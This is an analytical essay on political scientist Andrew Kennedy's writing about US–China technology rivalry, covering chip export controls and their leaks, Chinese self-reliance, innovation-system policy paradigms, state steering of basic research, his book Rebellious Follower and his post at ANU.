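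Kennedy calls export controls on advanced computer chips and tighter screening of investment important, and says that the United States could certainly put more into denying technology to China. But he doubts that these measures are enough on their own. Their effect depends on the technology and on who else sells it. The most advanced machines for printing chips are much easier to control than a chip that fits in a suitcase, because only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them and each is the size of a bus. Wider controls could need more help from allies, some of whom are less enthusiastic than Washington, and the existing controls have "hardly proven airtight".

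He therefore also wants the United States to invest in its own lead. He criticizes the Biden administration for trying to do this through industrial policy without the means to do it well. Two laws of 2022, the CHIPS and Science Act and the Inflation Reduction Act, put public money into semiconductors and green technology. Kennedy repeats his doubt that the government knows enough to choose well, and he questions whether the country has enough workers with the right skills, especially for making chips. Congress also gave the federal research agencies much less than the CHIPS and Science Act had authorized.

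He had raised the same doubt about Beijing in 2016, when he mostly wanted governments to stop picking winners. In the 2023 essay, he asked instead whether governments had "developed the capacity" to make industrial policy work, a question more compatible with Sung-Young Kim's idea of expert agencies.

His criticisms also indicate that he thinks American money should go to federal research, technical training, and people in government who can judge technologies and supply chains. Federal research was the most urgent of these by the time Kennedy's article came out. He described recent American policies as ranging "from inadequate to self-defeating", and the cuts to science in early 2025 are a fair example of a self-defeating policy. The Strategist's *US cuts to science and technology could fast-track China's tech dominance* (2025), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reported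 in February that the Trump administration was slashing the budgets of the National Institutes of Health, NASA and another national science institution. It also put China ahead of the United States in the volume of high-impact research in 57 of 64 critical technologies.

That count measures research papers, so it doesn't show which industries China leads. According to The Strategist, America's main remaining advantage was in putting technology to use. Kennedy's figure of 83 percent is now out of date, because China has passed the United States in total R&D spending, according to *U.S.–China Competition for Global Leadership in Science and Technology*. That paper comes from the Association of American Universities, which has an interest in more research funding. The change makes Kennedy's case for offense more pressing, but it also makes offense harder to carry out, because the United States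 can no longer count on outspending China.

### Did American restrictions make China more self-reliant?

Kennedy's warning that restriction intensifies China's pursuit of self-reliance is one of his more testable claims. In *Driven to Self-Reliance*, Tan, Dallas and colleagues (2025) examined more than half a million science and technology articles published in over 650 Chinese newspapers between 2005 and 2021. They compared changes in coverage with official policies and leaders' speeches from the same years.

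Tan and colleagues start from a change in China's behavior that neither realist nor liberal theories of international relations can fully explain. Realists expect states to distrust dependence on others at all times, while liberals expect trade to bind states together. For about three decades China did roughly what liberals expected, joining global networks and supporting open innovation at home. It then turned to self-help, a change for which Tan and colleagues cite Kennedy and Lim.

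They argue that China's government learned from "knowledge shocks", unexpected events that seem to reveal how risky dependence is. Chinese agencies have different priorities and do not naturally agree about foreign technology, but leaders can use a shock to align them. Tan and colleagues identify two shocks. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, exposed the reach of American electronic surveillance, and in 2018 the United States began to isolate Chinese technology companies. Before the shocks, China had tried to build up its own technology to promote development while staying connected to the rest of the world. Afterward, security became the main reason for self-reliance, and the government reorganized its institutions to put more weight on resilience and central control.

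This supports Kennedy, but supporters of export controls can use it too. The first shock was a spying scandal unrelated to export controls, so a more generous trade policy would not have prevented it. China had also announced "Made in China 2025" three years before the second shock. Kennedy's word "intensifying" is about right, because China was already looking for ways to depend less on foreigners, and the restrictions sped up that search and gave it a different purpose.

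The state controls the newspapers, so they are good evidence of the official line but weaker evidence of what caused it. Xi Jinping became leader of the Communist Party in November 2012, seven months before Snowden's disclosures, and he might have pushed for security and central control even without them. The timing in 2018 is easier to interpret because China had no change of leader that year.

The study also measures what China's government wanted and how it organized itself, rather than what China can make. People who favor strict controls can accept all of its findings and reply that China can want a technology, such as a certified jet engine, without having it. If the controls keep a critical technology out of reach for a decade, some extra Chinese determination may be acceptable.

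### How much the controls leak

There is evidence that the controls hurt China's chip industry. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, cites observers who called the Biden administration's restrictions "a painful blow" to the industry and said that earlier sanctions had left Huawei "crippled". Observers also reported that Chinese chipmakers were short of equipment, which caused severe bottlenecks and limited the number of usable chips they could produce. Some of these judgments were premature, since Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip in August 2023. But Huawei may still have lost several years, and the controls were meant to cause equipment shortages.

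Kennedy's charge that the controls leak has held up well. Until very recently, a large gap let Chinese AI companies use advanced chips (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia without importing them, by working through data centers in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, responded with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

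A company that rents computing time abroad may just be using something the controls did not cover, so "evasion" describes smuggling better than it describes what the rule addresses. A government can close this kind of gap by writing a better rule, while stopping smugglers takes inspectors and help from other governments. Enforcing the new rule will also take some of that help, since someone has to find out who is really renting the machines.

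The rule has also produced some of the best evidence for stricter controls. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 article in *The Business Times*, cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. That is a forecast, and nobody has yet seen how the rule works in practice. But if Moonshot is right, Chinese suppliers still cannot replace what Moonshot gets from Nvidia, four years after the United States restricted advanced chips. China has intensified its pursuit of self-reliance, as Kennedy said it would, but it has not yet succeeded in this field.

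Getting allies to cooperate is a more lasting difficulty. During the Cold War, the United States and its partners limited exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The controls caused jealousy and quarrels between allies, even though conditions for cooperation were better then than they are now. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of the equipment that chip factories need, have helped this time by tightening their own export rules in 2023. But they lose sales as a result, and would lose more by matching each new American rule.

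Controls that delay Chinese companies by six months or a year are valuable if the United States uses the time to extend its lead. That is a reason to want both the stricter rules and the research budgets that Kennedy asked for.

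## How ideas shape Chinese science policy, 2024 to 2026

While writing about the rivalry with the United States, Kennedy also returned to the kind of question he had asked in his first book, about what leaders believe and where their beliefs come from. In 2016 he had argued that a country trying to lead in technology needs its government to step back from directing research. China's leaders evidently thought otherwise, and since 2024 Kennedy has tried to explain how they came to that view.

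### Policy paradigms

In *The process of paradigm change*, Kennedy (2024) uses the concept of a policy paradigm to explain the beliefs behind STI policy. A policy paradigm is a layered set of beliefs about what a policy is for and how it should work. The political scientist Peter Hall made the concept well known in 1993, when he used it to explain how British governments moved from Keynesian to monetarist economics. Hall distinguished the goals of a policy from the instruments for reaching them and the settings of those instruments. Finance ministers adjust the settings in nearly every budget but rarely change the goals, and they usually do so only after failures that the old beliefs cannot explain.

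Kennedy likewise treats the beliefs behind STI policy as a hierarchy. A government can double its tax credit for R&D without anyone asking why the state supports R&D at all. Within this hierarchy, a paradigm can also have variants, because people who agree about where innovation comes from may still disagree about how much the state should do to produce it.

After the Second World War, most Western governments funded science because they believed companies spent too little on research when competitors shared the benefits. They expected industry to put the results to use. In the 1980s, economists who studied Japan began to doubt that industry would do this automatically. A country could have excellent laboratories and still innovate badly if its companies, universities and government agencies learned little from one another. This newer view, which Kennedy calls the innovation systems policy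 paradigm, holds that governments should support the connections between these institutions as well as research. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, promoted it heavily in the 1990s.

Lindner, Edler and Daimer (2024) apply the same concept to the OECD countries in *Understanding Paradigm Change in Science, Technology, and Innovation Policy*. They concentrate on change from within, as the understanding of innovation developed. Kennedy studies what happens when the innovation systems paradigm arrives from abroad, and argues that the result depends on local ideology about state intervention in the economy. This paradigm is probably easier to adapt than most, since its supporters agree that connections matter but not on who should make them.

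### From innovation systems to guided innovation

The idea was useful to China because research institutes and factories in the planned economy had often answered to different ministries, and scientists had little reason to care whether a factory could use their work. The Communist Party had been trying to bring research and industry together since 1985. In December 1997 the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's largest research organization, sent the leadership a report urging it to build a national innovation system. Jiang Zemin, then China's top leader, endorsed the report in February 1998, and the academy began a large reform program that year.

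By 2006 the phrase had an official definition. In the 15-year science plan that launched the megaprojects, the government described a system in which companies, universities and institutes interact closely, the market plays a basic role in allocating resources, and the government leads. A Western economist of innovation would have accepted most of this but might have questioned the government's leading role. Kennedy calls the combination guided innovation. Chinese officials had accepted the foreign diagnosis that the parts of the system were badly connected, and had given the state the job of connecting them.

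*Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein, 2026) gives a good picture of what this guidance now involves. The government sorts industries into future industries (such as quantum computing and humanoid robots), emerging industries (whose products are ready to sell) and traditional industries (such as textiles). It concentrates its support on the links between them. For example, a textile company that buys new machinery becomes more competitive and gives the machinery maker a first market. Officials also increasingly match small firms with large ones, or companies with research institutes.

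Innovation consortia are a clear example of the matchmaking. In their proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2021, Party leaders called for companies to lead groups of universities and institutes on major national research projects. China now has hundreds of such consortia. In principle they put companies in charge of finding out what research is useful, as innovation systems theorists recommend, but a lot depends on whether officials choose the companies better than they did for the megaprojects.

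According to Schindowski and colleagues, firms now compete for state support in something like a tournament, and the winners get better access to resources such as capital, land and data. This could reduce patron–client ties, because firms must compete successfully before they get that access, but it could also entrench early winners. They do not try to measure these effects, but they cite interviews in which managers and consultants described firms hiring specialists to navigate the subsidy programs. Some of the effort that researchers once spent getting to know officials may now go into filling out forms.

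The same paper has some of the best evidence for Kennedy's claim about ideology. In introductions to Marxist classics that he wrote in the late 1990s, Xi Jinping, then a provincial official, treated markets as a method for realizing socialism and wanted the state to keep guiding them. He held this belief more than a decade before he could act on it nationally, so he did not make it up to justify his policies. But Xi's belief cannot explain the 2006 plan, which other leaders adopted while he was still in the provinces. Kennedy's theory therefore works only if the Party more generally shares the belief in state guidance.

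Chinese policymakers have also continued to draw on ideas from abroad. In the proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in October 2025, Party leaders called for combining "efficient markets" with a "proactive government". Schindowski and colleagues trace the wording to New Structural Economics, the school of thought of Justin Lin, a former chief economist of the World Bank. Lin ranks eighth in an index that measures the influence of more than 700 economic policy advisers in China. He argues that governments should mostly help industries that suit a country's existing strengths. China's government also spends heavily on advanced semiconductors, where the country is behind. Lin allows exceptions for strategic industries, but the leadership seems to have adopted his wording and only part of his advice.

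Kennedy presents the Chinese case as a way to "probe the plausibility" of his theory, which in political science means a first check on whether a theory is worth testing properly. The Chinese case fits the theory, but a proper test would need to compare countries that held different beliefs about the state and that received the innovation systems paradigm at around the same time.

### Steering science

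Basic research is especially hard for governments to guide because its uses are not yet known. In *Guiding science in China*, an article in *Science*, Kennedy (2025) describes how Chinese policymakers have stepped up their efforts to make research serve economic, environmental and security priorities.

Since January 2022, a revised statute has set four directions for Chinese science, according to Poo's *New focus on basic research in China's advancement in science and technology* (2022): the world's scientific frontiers, economic challenges, major domestic needs and people's health. The statute also defines a national "strategic" research force, made up of national laboratories, national research institutes, top universities and leading companies. In 2023 the Party set up a central commission to oversee science and technology. The Hoover Institution's *China Refocuses Its Science and Technology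 Ecosystem on Innovation and Security* (2025) also reports more targeted research, closer ties between universities, industry and the military, and greater secrecy.

Chinese researchers had complained about steering well before this. In *China’s science, technology, engineering, and mathematics (STEM) research environment*, a survey from 2018, 466 researchers answered a question about the system's problems, and only 5 percent saw none. The survey describes national, regional and local priority lists, and researchers who had to reshape their projects to get funding. Respondents most often complained of short-term thinking, and most often suggested less official interference and more freedom.

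Kennedy also finds an opposing trend, a growing recognition that research driven by curiosity helps to produce "original innovation". Chinese leaders want this kind of innovation, meaning discoveries and inventions that start in China instead of improving on foreign ones. Supporting curiosity-driven research conflicts with serving national goals, at least when money is short, because an official who funds only projects with a clear national purpose will turn down some of the work that leads to unexpected results.

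Xi brought up basic research again in a speech in Shanghai on April 30, 2026. He wanted a gradually larger share of research funds for it and stronger planning from the top. Mu-ming Poo, a neuroscientist who has directed a brain research center at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, defends this combination in *China’s new initiative on basic research* (2026). He argues that basic research should have clear overall goals even if scientists are free to choose how to reach them. He writes that China cannot afford the American practice of giving out tens of thousands of biomedical grants a year without demanding results.

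Poo's two examples support his argument less than he thinks. One is Shinya Yamanaka's discovery of how to turn ordinary body cells back into stem cells. Yamanaka had a goal, but he chose it himself, which most defenders of free exploration would welcome. The other is an experimental thorium reactor in Gansu province, where researchers solved a series of well-defined scientific problems. The reactor is a success for planning, but American engineers had run a molten-salt reactor in the 1960s, so Chinese planners knew roughly what they were aiming for. This is close to Kennedy's point in 2016 that officials direct research best when somebody else has already shown the way.

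Kennedy places China within a broader international shift toward using science for national purposes and warns of the risks. One is that governments will rely on each other for the research they no longer fund. Scientists publish most basic research, so a country can neglect its own curiosity-driven science without losing much as long as other countries keep funding theirs. If they all shift funding toward the same national priorities, there will be less basic research to draw on, and more of what remains may be secret.

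### *Rebellious Follower*

Kennedy's third book, *Rebellious Follower*, extends the argument to the whole history of the People's Republic and looks back at the arrival of Western science in the nineteenth century. Oxford University Press published it online, free to read, on April 28, 2026, and scheduled the hardback for July. Kennedy asks why China's leaders, who have wanted to make the country a technology power since 1949, have pursued that goal in so many different ways. He attributes the changes to the paradigms they took from abroad and sometimes adapted or resisted, as the title suggests.

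The book highlights two paradigms that were influential worldwide in the past century. The later one appears, from the 2024 article, to be the innovation systems paradigm. The earlier one is presumably the belief that a state can build science and technology directly, by paying for research and organizing it. The Soviet Union did this through central planning, and the United States mostly through grants and contracts.

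One of Kennedy's main episodes is the creation of China's scientific establishment in the 1950s, and other historians' work shows why both words of the title suit it. The new government needed scientists it did not trust. Most of the leading ones had trained in the West, many of them in the United States, and in the early 1950s the Party put them through a "Thought Remolding" campaign. Zuoyue Wang's *Chinese Debates over Basic Research* (2018) treats this as the first of three periods when the proper balance between basic and applied research became a political question.

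Soviet advisers supplied a model for organizing these people. In January 1955 Viktor Kovda, a Soviet soil scientist advising the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, proposed ways to plan research nationwide. The following year, hundreds of Chinese scientists and a group of Soviet experts drew up a plan for 1956 to 1967, with 57 major tasks and emergency measures for fields such as computing and semiconductors. The British physicist J. D. Bernal had also argued for planning science in the 1930s. The Chinese planners added their own rule, *renwu dai xueke*, or letting tasks lead the disciplines, which meant that a field of science would grow if a national mission needed it.

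Some scientists worried that this left no place for theory. The planners added a task on basic theoretical problems in the natural sciences at the suggestion of Zhou Enlai, the prime minister. Xi offered much the same compromise in Shanghai 70 years later.

China followed the Soviet Union enthusiastically at first. Matten (2019), in *Turning Away from the Big Brother*, describes *Knowledge is Power*, a popular science magazine that started in 1956 and copied the style and even the name of a Soviet one. But China's leaders soon disagreed about how much they still needed to learn from the Soviet Union. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, which put the enthusiasm of the masses ahead of the judgment of experts. The Soviet Union withdrew its advisers in 1960, and China looked elsewhere for technical knowledge.

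Mao's rebellion did enormous damage, but the missions in the 1956 plan survived it. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and launched a satellite in 1970. *Evolution and Features of China's Central Government Funding System for Basic Research* also credits the rule about tasks and disciplines with synthetic insulin and the malaria drug artemisinin, whose discovery won China's only Nobel Prize in the natural sciences. The list is respectable but short for a large country over two decades, and it doesn't show what happened in fields that no mission needed.

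The book's account extends to "innovation-driven development", a strategy that Party leaders adopted in 2012 and set out at length in a 2016 document. There they treated innovation as a joint effort of companies, universities, institutes and regions, as an innovation systems theorist would. They also devoted a chapter to combining civilian and military technology, and warned about foreign-controlled technologies.

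By 2026, the description of China as a "follower" may have been going out of date. In recent statements translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*, Xi describes China as turning from a participant in world science into "a pioneer and leader". Western governments have meanwhile taken up industrial policy, partly in response to China. Kennedy's theory covers ideas that spread to China, and it will need some extension if more ideas begin to spread from China to other countries.

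Artificial intelligence seems marginal to the book. The publisher's description mentions it once, among the issues that Chinese policies affect. No independent review seems to have appeared by the start of December 2026, which is not unusual for an academic book in its first year. The Crawford School of Public Policy's *New book explores China’s search for technology leadership* calls it "a landmark study", but Crawford is Kennedy's employer and helped pay for the open-access edition. The article also points out that Kennedy used Chinese primary sources that were previously unavailable or neglected by scholars, and these may be useful even to readers who reject his theory.

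### Ideas, interests and threats

Many scholars would explain the same changes with less emphasis on beliefs. For the 1950s, the obvious alternative explanation is fear of the United States. China had just fought the Americans in Korea, and the 1956 planners gave priority to fields that mattered for nuclear weapons and missiles. Almost any Chinese government would have wanted a bomb in those circumstances. But the American threat explains the leaders' goals better than their methods. The threat persisted from 1956 to 1958, yet the leadership went from relying on experts and a plan to Mao's mass campaigns.

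Explanations of the 2006 plan tend to involve the bureaucracy. Schindowski and colleagues cite an argument that foreign competition, as China joined the World Trade Organization, gave more bargaining power to the agencies that favored state guidance. They also write that disputes over patents and standards convinced officials that offering foreign companies market access in return for technology no longer worked. A book by Yutao Sun and Cong Cao, presented on Cambridge University Press's blog Fifteen Eighty Four (2023), explains innovation policy by the network of agencies that make it. Sun and Cao find that the concentration of power within the network and intervention through the policy agenda help to sustain it, whereas such networks in industrialized countries mostly organize themselves.

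Kennedy could accept much of this. An agency that gains power still needs a program, and the innovation systems paradigm provided one. A skeptic would reply that the agencies simply picked the foreign idea that gave them the most to do. It would help to find cases in which officials stuck to the paradigm even though their own agency lost money or influence as a result. Without such cases, it is difficult to tell whether officials sincerely believed in guidance or adopted the idea because it suited them.

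The security explanation of Tan and colleagues is most persuasive for recent years. Government leadership of the innovation system was official policy by 2006, seven years before the first of their two shocks, so the shocks cannot have created guided innovation, though they may well have tightened it. Cheung (2025), in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, thinks the Chinese authorities are building a "highly capable model" for strategic fields. But if security were the main motive throughout, guidance should be heavy in semiconductors and light in most other industries. Security is a hard way to explain the government's efforts to upgrade textile and clothing companies, which make much more sense if its leaders believe that guiding industry is a normal part of governing.

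### Kennedy's position at ANU

Kennedy is still an associate professor at the Crawford School of Public Policy, the only position listed on his current Australian National University profile. He has also led the school's Policy and Governance program (POGO), though he may since have passed that job on. He took over the program from Sara Bice, probably in late 2022 or 2023. The school's announcement is undated, but in it Kennedy mentioned helping to review the Master of Public Policy degree in 2022 and spoke of the pandemic as over. He had also served on the committees that developed the degree in 2017. He hoped to get his colleagues, who had degrees in at least five fields, to spend more time together.
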